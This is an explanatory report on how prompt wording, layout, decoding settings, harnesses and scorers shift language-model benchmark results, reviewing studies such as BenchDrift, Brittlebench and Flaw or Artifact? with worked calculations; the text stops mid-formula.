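# Protocol drift in language model evaluation: how prompts, settings and scorers change results, and what to report with them

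## What is protocol drift?

Protocol drift is the change in a language model's test result when the test conditions change but the model does not. A language model is a program that continues a text with likely words; assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers, buyers and public bodies find out what a model can do, and how it tends to answer, by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks and scoring its responses. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes such automated tests as "a common measurement instrument". The result depends on both the model and the protocol, which is how the evaluator words the questions, samples the answers and scores them.

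### How a test produces a result

Suppose a test has 100 multiple-choice chemistry questions. Each question, with its options and correct answer, is an item. The evaluator inserts each question and its options into the same prompt template, a fixed text and layout that might begin "Answer with the letter of the correct option" and list the options on separate lines. The model receives the completed prompt and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and gives the longer text back to the model, repeating this until the answer ends.

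Decoding settings control how the software picks each piece. Temperature sets how strongly it favours the most likely pieces, top-p cuts off the unlikely tail, a seed fixes the starting point of the random number generator, and a maximum length limits the answer's length. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely piece, answers vary in practice, for instance because of how a provider batches requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union.

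A scorer then turns the answer text into a mark. For the chemistry questions, the scorer may be a rule that looks for a letter from A to D, or it may compare the probabilities the model gave to the four letters. For an essay, it may be a human reader or a second language model with written marking instructions (an "LLM judge"). The evaluator then combines the marks, usually by averaging them. If the model had several attempts at each item, the evaluator can average the attempts, take the majority answer, or give credit when any attempt succeeded. These methods measure different things, and a score that gives credit for any success cannot fall as the number of attempts grows.

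Some answers yield no usable score. Suppose a model answers 100 chemistry questions and gets 72 right and 18 wrong. On the other ten, it refuses, hits the length limit, or writes "the second option" where the scoring rule expects a letter. Coverage, the share of intended items and conditions that yielded a usable score, is then 90%. The same answers give an accuracy of 80% if the evaluator drops those ten, or 72% if the evaluator counts them as wrong.

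Tests of agents, in which a model works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, also need a harness. This is the software around the model that runs the test, supplies the tools and manages what the model sees at each step. Many authors call it a scaffold. The harness can do much of the work itself. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited a data-collection benchmark of their own whose harness retried failed requests, fetched all the pages, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

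Zhang and colleagues therefore write a score as S(m, c, j), a function of the model m, the scaffold c and the scorer j. Their complaint about leaderboards is that these fix one c and one j and then read the number as a property of m alone. Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, spell out the same dependence for a single question. Given a question x and a protocol π, the model produces a response r with some probability p(r | x, π). The scorer compares r with the reference answer y and returns a mark h(r, y) between 0 and 1. The expected mark is

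c(x, y; π) = E[h(r, y)], with r drawn from p(r | x, π),

and a benchmark score estimates the average of this quantity over the items. The protocol π appears inside the expectation, so there is no version of the score without it. Capability in this sense is "not a protocol-free constant", as Song and colleagues put it.

### From a score to a profile, and from a profile to a distance

Accuracy is a single number, and higher is better. Many tests instead report a measured profile, a set of scores on several dimensions that describes, for example, a model's personality traits, its political attitudes, or how it portrays particular people and groups. Such a profile usually has no correct value, so a change in it doesn't by itself show whether the model did better or worse.

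*VIBE* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026) measures profiles of the last sort. Models write about politicians, countries, religions and other targets, and a judge model rates how each text presents its target on three scales: valence (unfavourable to favourable), arousal (calm to tense) and dominance (powerless to powerful). The Khmer Rouge and the Rohingya, for example, both score near zero on valence but at opposite ends of dominance, a difference that the valence scale alone would miss.

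Write P(m, q) for the profile of model m under condition q, and q₀ for a reference condition that the evaluator declares in advance, such as a neutral request with default settings and a named scorer. Protocol drift is the distance between the two profiles:

D(m, q) = ‖P(m, q) − P(m, q₀)‖

With the usual Euclidean distance and three dimensions, this is

D = √[(v − v₀)² + (a − a₀)² + (d − d₀)²]

For a single score such as accuracy it reduces to the plain difference between two numbers, with the sign removed.

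In an invented example, an evaluator asks a model to describe the mayor of a small town, and scorer A rates the texts from 0 to 1 on the three scales. The evaluator then rewords the request, next asks for a letter from a furious resident, and finally gives the original texts to scorer B.

| Condition | Scorer | Valence | Arousal | Dominance | Distance from reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
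| Neutral request (reference) | A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Same request, reworded | A | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Letter from a furious resident | A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Neutral request, original texts | B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

For the furious letter, the differences are −0.40, +0.40 and −0.20. Their squares are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, which add up to 0.36, and the square root of 0.36 is 0.60.

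The number gives the distance from the reference but not the direction, so a letter full of praise could be just as far from it as the furious one. The choice of reference condition is a convention, and there is no reason to treat the model's profile under the neutral request as its "true" one. Drift can also be measured between pairs of conditions. Chetvergov and colleagues report distances of this kind, although their formula defines drift from a reference.

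A distance also can't be negative, so two runs under the same protocol will be a small distance apart whenever sampling varies. The evaluator can't interpret the 0.02 in the table without first repeating the reference condition a few times and measuring how much those runs differ.

Averages also hide changes that cancel out. *The Wording Effect* (2026) counts flips in both directions on individual questions. It uses "positive drift" for cases where the model fails the original wording and succeeds on a variation, and "negative drift" for the reverse. If eight of our 100 chemistry questions flip one way and eight flip the other, accuracy stays the same and D is zero, even though the model's success changed on 16 questions. Changes can also cancel out when an evaluator averages profiles over many people or groups before taking the distance.

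### Rewording, asking for something else, and changing the instrument

The lower three rows of the table differ in kind, but the literature often groups such changes together. Chetvergov and colleagues, for example, use "protocol drift" to cover the language of the instructions, role-play and emotional situations. The kind of change matters more than its size to a reader who wants to know what a large D implies about a model.

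A meaning-preserving variation changes a prompt's wording or layout but leaves the task and its correct answer unchanged, so the score should stay about the same. If it changes by more than it does across repeated runs of the same prompt, part of the original score came from the wording, and a score from one wording is an unreliable estimate of what the model knows.

Evaluators applied this standard to language software before chat assistants existed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrowed it from software testing, where engineers check that an irrelevant change to the input does not change the output. The paper's "invariance tests" alter a text in a way that should not affect the answer. For example, changing Cuba to Canada in a tweet about an airline should not change whether a program classifies the tweet as positive or negative. Google's commercial service, one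 of those tested, failed in 20.8% of cases when place names were swapped this way. The swap changes the tweet's meaning but preserves the correct label, which is a weaker requirement than preserving the meaning.

Producing variations that preserve even the correct answer is also harder than it looks. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, cites a check of several standard techniques in which a significant portion of the altered texts no longer had the original correct answer, or human raters disagreed about it. When a model appears to fail on such a text, the rewording may be at fault. *The Wording Effect* therefore includes a validation step and counts a flip only if the variation keeps the same correct answer. The validator and the judge are both language models, so the study reran its pipeline with other models in those roles to see whether the measured drift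 depended on them.

The furious resident prompt asks for a different text, so a model that produced the same balanced paragraph as before would have ignored the request. The distance of 0.60 therefore at least partly measures how far the model followed the prompt. The same applies to any condition that assigns a role, sets an emotional scene or changes the task (in the VIBE study, situations moved profiles the most). But a model playing an angry customer should still choose the same answer to a chemistry question, unless the role gives it a reason to get chemistry wrong. The evaluator therefore has to decide, before looking at the results, which scores the condition should change and in which direction. Ribeiro and colleagues also have a test for this, the "directional expectation test". For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet directed at an airline should not make a program rate the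 tweet's sentiment as more positive.

That decision is harder for open-ended writing. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark suite, restricts its invariance tests to classification, question answering and information retrieval, because in long-form writing it is hard to specify how the reference answer should change with the prompt. Some conditions are also borderline. Song and colleagues vary the standing instructions that precede each question, and count "be concise" and "be cautious and verify" as harmless variants of one protocol. The question and its correct answer stay the same, but an instruction to verify encourages the model to work through the problem before it answers, and an instruction to be concise discourages that. I'd treat these as changes in what the evaluator asks for, at least on problems where working things out helps.

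In the last row of the table, scorer B rated the same text as scorer A, and the profile changed by 0.30, half the change caused by the furious letter. The model wrote nothing new, so the 0.30 measures only disagreement between the scorers. Disagreement of this size is realistic. Chetvergov and colleagues had two judge models rate the same 13,065 texts, and the ratings differed by 0.232 on average.

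Changing the scoring rule can change results by far more than that. Zhang and colleagues submitted made-up records to their benchmark's original scorer, which checked a submission's form and its description of itself. The made-up records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct records. When scored against the true data, the made-up records got 0 and the correct records got 1.

The choice of scale also changes the numbers. The VIBE project uses three scales, running from 0 to 1, from −1 to 1 and from 1 to 9. The furious letter's distance of 0.60 on the 0-to-1 scale is 1.20 on the −1-to-1 scale and 4.80 on the 1-to-9 scale, so anyone comparing distances across studies has to convert them to a common scale first.

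In practice, a protocol change can fall into more than one category. Suppose a new template leads the model to write "the second option" more often, but the scoring rule still looks for a letter. Accuracy falls because the rule doesn't match these answers, even though the evaluator only reworded the request and the model's knowledge of chemistry hasn't changed. Reading the raw answers, or rescoring them with a more tolerant rule, will show whether the answers got worse or the scorer missed correct ones.

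### What the term leaves out

This report uses "protocol drift" in the same sense as Chetvergov and colleagues do in their August 2026 paper. The concern predates the term, as the 2020 tests show, and researchers were measuring the effects of prompt formatting in the early 2020s.

"Drift" has several other meanings in current work. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses it for the gap between a model's answers and expert-validated reference answers, which can be large even if the test never changes. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) includes variation between exact repeats of one prompt, which is part of the scatter an evaluator should subtract before claiming protocol drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tracks changes in a model's persona over long programming sessions. These changes count as protocol drift only if the evaluator treats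 the session's length or content as a test condition and compares it with a declared reference.

Protocol drift does not include silent model updates. A company that offers a model over the internet may replace it with a newer version under the same name, so a test repeated months later may give different results under an identical protocol. In P(m, q), m has changed but q has not. The distinction is less clear when the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may compress a model's numerical values to reduce computing costs, or limit how much text it can take in, and that such changes are hard to detect from overall scores. An evaluator who switches from one provider of a model to another has changed the protocol. If an evaluator's only provider changes its setup without notice, the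 evaluator no longer has the fixed model that the definition requires, and can't attribute a difference in results to the protocol without rerunning the reference condition at the same time as the new one.

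## How much do wording and layout move scores on questions with a right answer?

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested whether prompt layout affects the scores of the open models of the time. They wrote a small grammar of prompt formats. Each format sets the field names (such as "Passage" and "Answer"), the mark after each name (a colon, a dash or a line break), the spacing between fields, the capitalisation, and the style of the option labels, such as (A) or [I]. Layout should affect scores less than anything else an evaluator can change, because none of these choices alters the question.

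The test covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each few-shot prompt contained one or five worked examples before the real question, and the team kept those examples and their order fixed. For each task, the team sampled ten formats and measured the spread, the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. GPT-3.5, a commercial model from OpenAI, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 when the team searched 320 formats. The spread persisted in larger models, with more worked examples, and after instruction tuning (extra training on following requests).

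Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format worked for one model correlated only weakly with how well it worked for another, so a single fixed format favours some models over others. They also measured how often changing the format reverses a comparison. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points under one format, the order reversed by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items, so testing more questions would not have revealed the problem.

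### One character between the examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates one worked example from the next, normally a line break. They tried 30 options, including "#", "&" and "?", on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to mathematics. Accuracy varied by 16 percentage points for Llama-3.1-70B, 18 for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o's accuracy varied by 46 points, from 79% with "@" to 33% with "?". On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the four open models varied by only 2 to 10 points, so the spread on one test does not reliably predict the spread on another.

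A spread also depends only on the highest and lowest scores. GPT-4o scored between 65% and 79% with 27 of the 30 separators. On a test of everyday common sense, Gemma's spread was 16 points, but 29 of its 30 scores lay within 2.4 points of each other, and the score with the question mark as separator accounts for the rest of the spread. Su and colleagues compared option probabilities for the open models but had to extract GPT-4o's answers from its text with a custom rule, so the scorer may have contributed to GPT-4o's spread.

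Even ordinary separators changed the comparison between models, though:

| Separator | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line break | 54.0 | 52.5 | 52.0 |
| Exclamation mark | 60.2 | 65.0 | 48.0 |

The three models score nearly the same on MMLU with line breaks as separators, but Qwen leads Llama by 17 points with exclamation marks. Su and colleagues claim that the right separator can put any model in the lead, but in their full results Gemma or Qwen beats Llama-3.1-8B with all 30 separators.

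Some of the lost accuracy seems to come from models failing to detect where one example ends. When the team added a line to the prompt that named the separator, Qwen's average on MMLU rose from 50% to 64%. Training also affects how much the choice of separator changes scores. A 3-billion-parameter Llama that the team fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data varied by only one or two points across all 30 separators on all three tests, so small models do not always show large swings.

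### Newer and larger models

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, repeated the format experiment with nearly the same kinds of layout change on 52 tasks from the same collection. On ten of those tasks they also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, which were among the leading models that year. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, against 16 for Llama-3.1-8B and 19 for Qwen2.5-7B. On single tasks, the spread for the two large models still reached 8 to 10 points.

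The same study compared remedies. Asking each question in several formats and taking the majority answer cut the spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Fine-tuning small models on varied formats made them more accurate but reliably reduced the spread in only one of eight models. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work that instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves sensitivity largely unchanged.

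Other work also finds that larger models are less sensitive to format, but still affected by it. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites an experiment with plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts in which layout mattered less for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) tested the same knowledge in four answer formats, including multiple choice and open answers. Larger models were more consistent, but they still answered many more questions correctly in at least one format than in all four. This is a harsher test than changing the layout, because picking an option is easier than producing the answer unaided.

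In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that larger models stop being sensitive to prompt changes. They applied four groups of changes to six multiple-choice tests. Word-level changes include typos, deleted small words and words run together. Padding adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrasing rewrites the question. The table gives the drop in accuracy points from the clean prompt to the worst change in each group, averaged over the six tests.

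| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The results for word-level changes support the team's claim, because the commercial models lose about as much as the open ones. The results for padding don't support it, since Llama-3.1-8B loses more than ten times as much as Claude. Some loss is expected when words are missing or merged, because the question becomes harder to read. Its correct answer stays the same, as three human annotators and a judge model confirmed in nearly every case they checked. GPT-5's loss of 5.7 points on paraphrases is harder to excuse, although the team ran it with minimal reasoning, which understates what the model can do. Step-by-step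 reasoning helped Claude only a little, reducing its average drop on the three most damaging word-level changes from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Swapping two adjacent models is enough to count as an altered ranking. A rank correlation is more informative because it measures how much the order changed. It equals 1 when the order is unchanged and 0.94 after one such swap. When the prompts had no worked examples, padding with quotation marks or line breaks gave average correlations of 0.63 to 0.67, so the order changed considerably. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.87 to 0.91.

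### BenchDrift: rewording the questions themselves

Sclar's formats change only what surrounds a question, but *The Wording Effect*, published by IBM researchers in August 2026, rewrites the question itself. Its pipeline, BenchDrift, makes four kinds of change. One example asks for the total thickness of four books on a shelf, which is 188 mm. A linguistic change makes the request polite ("Would you be so kind as to calculate…"). A referential change renames things, so that "the second book" becomes "the next book". A pragmatic change adds a setting, in this case an artist's studio where the shelf is part of a display. A structural change breaks the problem into a series of smaller questions. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, answered 188 mm after each of the first three changes but replied that it had too little information after the structural one.

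The researchers tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic in words), MMLU and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics). Mistral-Large wrote variations of each problem, and GPT-OSS-120B, the validator, decided whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer. It was meant to accept "half an hour" for "30 minutes", for example, and reject "72 hours" for "8 days". An average of 20.2 variations per problem passed this check (range 3 to 92). Each tested model then answered the original and every surviving variation once, reasoning step by step at temperature zero, and Llama-3.3-70B marked the answers.

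They summarise each model's results with three accuracies. Reported accuracy is the usual score on the original wording. Best counts a problem as correct if the model solved it under any wording, and Worst counts it only if the model solved it under every wording. Write Pos for the share of all problems with at least one flip from wrong to right, and Neg for the share with at least one flip from right to wrong. Then

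Best = Reported + Pos

Worst = Reported − Neg

Phi-4's reported accuracy on GSM8K was 93.4%. Its Best score was 99.2%, which is 5.8 points higher, and its Worst was 38.2%, which is 55.2 points lower. Across all 24 pairs of model and benchmark, the gap between Best and Worst averaged 74.7 points.

*The Wording Effect* concludes that sensitivity to wording changes sign as models improve, rather than fading. Weak models gain more from rewording than they lose, while strong models lose far more than they gain, so the best models' scores depend most on wording. It also concludes that the most harmful rewordings are largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models.

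That agreement is compatible with the weak correlation that Sclar and colleagues found, because BenchDrift's 32 kinds of change differ greatly in severity. Models lost 48.9% of their correct answers when a problem was broken into smaller questions, and 11.7% when whitespace was added. A difference that large can easily hold across models. Sclar's formats were all about equally trivial, so their ranking is less likely to be the same from one model to another.

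### What the 74.7 points measure

Phi-4's 38.2% on GSM8K is a Worst score, which takes the least favourable variation separately for each problem. It combines failures from many different rewordings, and no single wording produced it. Subtracting the two equations gives Best − Worst = Pos + Neg, which is the share of problems where the model's correctness changed at least once. The 74.7-point gap therefore means that about three in four problems had at least one such change among their 20 or so variations, not that accuracy moved through a range of 74.7 points.

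The number of problems that a model fails on at least one variation rises with the number of variations tried. If a model fails each variation independently with probability q, the chance of at least one failure in n variations is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 5%, the model would fail at least once on 5% of the problems it first solved if given one variation of each, 64% if given 20, and 99% if given 92. A model that is right 95% of the time under any given wording would thus appear fragile on most problems. MMLU also has more variations than the other two benchmarks, so the gaps aren't directly comparable.

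Real flips aren't independent, and the paper's subsampling gives some idea of how they cluster. With about 13 variations per problem, 67.2% of problems drift, and a single random variation is enough to reveal 30% of those. One rewording therefore changed the outcome on about 20% of all problems. If every problem had the same 20% chance of flipping at each rewording, 13 rewordings would have flipped about 95% of problems. Only 67% flipped, so the flips are concentrated in a fragile subset. For these models, 20% is also a better estimate than 74.7% of how often a single rewording changes the outcome.

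*Brittlebench* provides a similar figure for other models, using a measure that doesn't grow with the number of variations. Romanou and colleagues split the variance in correctness into a part from differences in difficulty between items and a part from models answering the same item correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. Doubling the second part gives the probability that two randomly chosen wordings produce different outcomes on an item. For the commercial models, the second part was a little over a quarter of the total variance. At 90% accuracy the total is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a quarter of that is 0.0225, which doubles to disagreement on 4.5% of items. For most open models the second part was near one half of the total, which at 70% accuracy gives disagreement on 21% of items. Both percentages are upper limits on the effect of wording, because the team ran each prompt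 once and some of the disagreement may be chance.

The claim about strong models needs separate scrutiny. Suppose rewording flips every answer with the same probability p, whether the answer was right or wrong. A model with accuracy a then loses pa and gains p(1 − a), so

losses − gains = pa − p(1 − a) = p(2a − 1)

Losses minus gains rises in a straight line with accuracy and crosses zero at 50%, even though every model in the calculation is equally sensitive. *The Wording Effect* reports a correlation of 0.98 between the two, and much of that follows from this arithmetic, since a model at 93% accuracy has only 7 points left to gain. A constant p of 0.747 would give a slope of 1.49, but the reported slope is 1.08, partly because fewer problems flipped at the extremes. Phi-4 was nearly always right on GSM8K, and 61% of problems flipped. Mistral-7B was nearly always wrong on MATH-Hard, and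 47% flipped.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports a related pattern across 132,000 prompt variations, in which prompts that performed better on average were also more stable. Part of this could also be a ceiling effect, since scores near the maximum have little room to vary.

Weak models have few right answers to lose, so their scores can fall only a little. The last column below corrects for this on GSM8K by dividing each model's losses by the number of answers it originally got right.

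| Model | Worst | Reported | Best | Share of first-correct answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2 | 93.4 | 99.2 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 | 87.6 | 98.2 | 68% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.2 | 86.2 | 98.2 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 | 82.6 | 97.4 | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8 | 48.4 | 91.2 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 48.0 | 88.8 | 91% |
| Granite-34B-Code | 1.4 | 48.0 | 88.6 | 97% |

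This reverses the headline result. Of the questions it had answered correctly, Phi-4 missed 59% under at least one rewording, and Mistral-7B missed 94%. The pattern is the same on MATH-Hard, where the two strongest models missed 74% and the two weakest missed 100%. Model strength matters much less on MMLU, where Phi-4 missed 73% and Mistral-7B missed 74%. Some of a weak model's correct answers on a multiple-choice test are lucky guesses, and the model would not repeat those in all of 20 more attempts, whatever the wording.

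### Wording or chance?

*The Wording Effect* relies on temperature zero to remove sampling noise. Even if the same prompt then always gave the same answer, this would not show why an answer flipped between prompts. Suppose a model solves a problem in about half of its attempts when sampling is random. At temperature zero it produces one fixed chain of reasoning, which happens to be right. An extra space in the prompt shifts the probabilities slightly and changes an early step, and the new chain ends in a wrong answer. The flip shows that the model could easily get this problem right or wrong, and almost any disturbance might have had the same effect.

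Telling these cases apart would require sampling the original wording repeatedly, but BenchDrift collected only one answer per wording. Models lost 11.7% of their correct answers when whitespace was added, which gives a rough idea of the problem's size because whitespace doesn't change the meaning of a word problem. If that figure is about right, most of the 48.9% loss from breaking up the question is a real effect of the rewording, but a 15% loss from some other change would be hard to interpret. The results by confidence are consistent with this. Models lost 18.5% of their correct answers after a rewording when they had given high probability to the words of the original answer, compared with 38.1% when their confidence was low.

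No human checked the validator or the judge, which is a further source of doubt. In the reruns with other models in those roles, the ranking of models by fragility barely changed, but the average loss fell from 45.9 points to between 34.0 and 36.2. *The Wording Effect* treats this difference as within the confidence intervals of the main results, but those intervals extend at most 4.4 points either way. Changing only the model that wrote the variations made a difference of 1.7 points, so most of the drop, which is about a quarter of the original loss, probably comes from the choice of validator and judge.

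Some of the rewordings may also have changed the problems' meaning, since the list of transformations includes "content removal" and "added ambiguity". The structural version of the bookshelf problem appears in the paper only in shortened form, as a string of questions with none of the measurements. If the full version also lacked them, Phi-4 was right to say that it had too little information. Checking a few hundred flips by hand would show how common such cases are.

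### Single questions and averages

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) repeated each question, which BenchDrift does not do. They gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science problems, and asked each question 100 times under each prompt at temperature zero. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

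On one question, GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with one opening than with the other. On another, the difference was 63 points in the opposite direction. Chance would almost never produce differences this large, even though the researchers selected the ten largest each way and did not correct for having looked at 198 questions. With 100 attempts per prompt, the standard error of a difference is about 7 points at most, so chance might produce a 20-point difference somewhere among the 198 questions.

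The average hardly changed. The team counted a question as passed if the model got it right in at least 51, at least 90, or all 100 of its attempts. The two openings did not differ significantly for GPT-4o under any of these three rules. Under the 51-attempt rule, GPT-4o mini passed 6.6 percentage points more questions with "please". That was the only significant difference among six comparisons, so it is weak evidence that politeness helps.

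The pass rule mattered more than the opening. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o passed about 18 percentage points fewer questions when it had to be right all 100 times than when a majority was enough. Its answers to at least that share of questions varied between identical prompts at temperature zero, so BenchDrift's single answers may also have been noisy. When Meincke and colleagues removed the instruction on how to format the answer, the measured effect also depended on the pass rule. GPT-4o passed 8.6 percentage points fewer questions under the strict rule, but there was no statistically significant drop under the majority rule.

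Such flips cancel more completely on longer tests. If a rewording changes the success rate on each question by an amount that varies independently around zero, with standard deviation s, then the change in the average over n questions has standard deviation s/√n. With a typical change of 20 points per question and 198 questions, the average typically moves by about 1.4 points. An evaluator ranking models on a long test can therefore largely ignore a change of this kind, but it still matters to someone who relies on the model for one particular question, even if the model's benchmark score is good.

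Changes in scores on individual questions cancel out in the average only if they have no common direction. Typos, or a separator that stops a model from recognising where its examples end, can lower scores on most questions at once. The average then falls, and adding more questions to the test makes the estimate of the loss more precise but doesn't remove the loss.

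## How much of the drift comes from the scorer?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scorers that miss correct answers in an unfamiliar form, such as "the second option" when the scoring rule requires a letter. They recommend an LLM judge. If they are right, an evaluator could remove most of the drift by switching to a better scorer.

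### Three ways to mark one answer

Suppose a question asks which of four metals reacts most vigorously with water, and the correct option is B, sodium. The template, like one of Hua's, specifies the reply format "I have chosen option [choice]".

A scorer that compares answer probabilities takes the option letter most likely to come right after the prompt, without having the model write an answer. But this template requires the answer to begin with "I". Suppose "I" has a probability of 0.97, "A" 0.004 and "B" 0.002. The scorer picks A and marks the item wrong, although the model would have written "I have chosen option B". "A" may be more probable than "B" only because many English sentences begin with it.

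A string-matching scorer searches the reply for a pattern the evaluator chose, so its marks depend on that choice. An LLM judge receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and marks whether the reply matches the reference. The table shows how two plausible string rules and a competent judge would mark three correct replies.

| Reply | Letter after "answer is" | First stand-alone letter from A to D | LLM judge |
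| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer is B. | right | right | right |
| I have chosen option B. | no usable score | right | right |
| A close call, but sodium. | no usable score | wrong | right |

For open questions, evaluators often count shared words instead. The F1 score combines the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. In an example from Hua and colleagues, the reply is "Fifty years" and the reference is "50 years". Half the words match in each direction, so the correct reply gets an F1 of only 0.5. A template that encouraged the model to spell out numbers would lower its score on such questions even if every answer stayed correct.

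### Changing the scorer

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of their six tests were multiple-choice science exams (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond). The other three required free-form answers to questions about stories and film scripts (NarrativeQA), competition math problems (MATH) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). The team used GPT-4o to paraphrase the original prompts into 12 templates for each test, with the multiple-choice exams sharing one set. They scored each model with the test's usual method and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, except on the multiple-choice exams, where they used the usual method, comparing option probabilities, only for the open models.

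The largest change was for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge. When the scorer compared probabilities, the model's accuracy ranged from 25%, no better than guessing among four options, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. Under the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point. Average accuracy also rose under the judge, as expected if the old scorer had been missing correct answers. The average for Llama-2-7B, an older model, rose from 37% to 56%, and its standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2.

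The team also ranked the models under each template and averaged the rank correlation over all pairs of templates. The first two columns of numbers below use the same models in each row. The last column comes from a human check on one model per test.

| Test | Rank correlation, usual scorer | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same outcome under all 12 templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
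| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. An average of 0.92 would result if two in every five pairs of templates differed by one such swap and the rest agreed. On GPQA Diamond the average was 0.50, so the order of the four open models depended heavily on the template even with the judge.

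For GPQA Diamond, Hua and colleagues emphasise a higher figure of 0.90, which covers all seven models. But a ranking is easier to preserve when the models' scores are far apart, and on ARC-Challenge all three commercial models scored above all four open ones. The lower figure is more useful for choosing between similar models.

The multiple-choice comparison also changes more than the scorer. The judge read the model's written reply, while the probability scorer was applied before the model wrote anything, so some of the improvement may come from letting the model write its own answer. The remedy for an evaluator is the same either way, but the experiment doesn't show that a judge would do better than a careful string rule on the same written replies.

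One number in the paper can't be right. The text gives a range of 0.17, or 17 percentage points, for Gemma's accuracy under the judge, while the table gives a standard deviation of 0.0046 over the same 12 templates. For a given range R, the standard deviation is smallest when one template lies at each end and the other ten lie exactly halfway between. The two extremes are then R/2 from the mean, so

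smallest standard deviation = √[2(R/2)² / 12] = R/√24

A range of R = 0.17 requires a standard deviation of at least 0.035, more than seven times the 0.0046 in the table. A standard deviation of 0.0046 allows a range of at most 0.023, so the intended figure may have been 0.017. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, produced a standard deviation of 0.0048 for the same model. The table is therefore probably correct, which would mean the judge removed even more of Gemma's drift than the text claims.

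### What a better scorer leaves behind

The human check was meant to confirm that the judge was reliable, but it also shows how much drift remains. Three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates, 600 answers per test. They agreed closely with the judge, but found that the model's correctness was the same under every template for only 73% of questions. For the other 27%, they marked the model right under some templates and wrong under others, so the scorer didn't cause the difference. On GPQA Diamond, correctness varied for 48% of questions. *The Wording Effect* also found flips on individual questions when an LLM judge did the marking.

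The 27% counts questions with at least one change, so it would rise with more templates. The study's agreement statistic, Fleiss's kappa (κ), gives a fairer estimate. Write D for the chance that two randomly chosen templates lead to different outcomes on a question, and p for overall accuracy. Then

κ = 1 − D / [2p(1 − p)]

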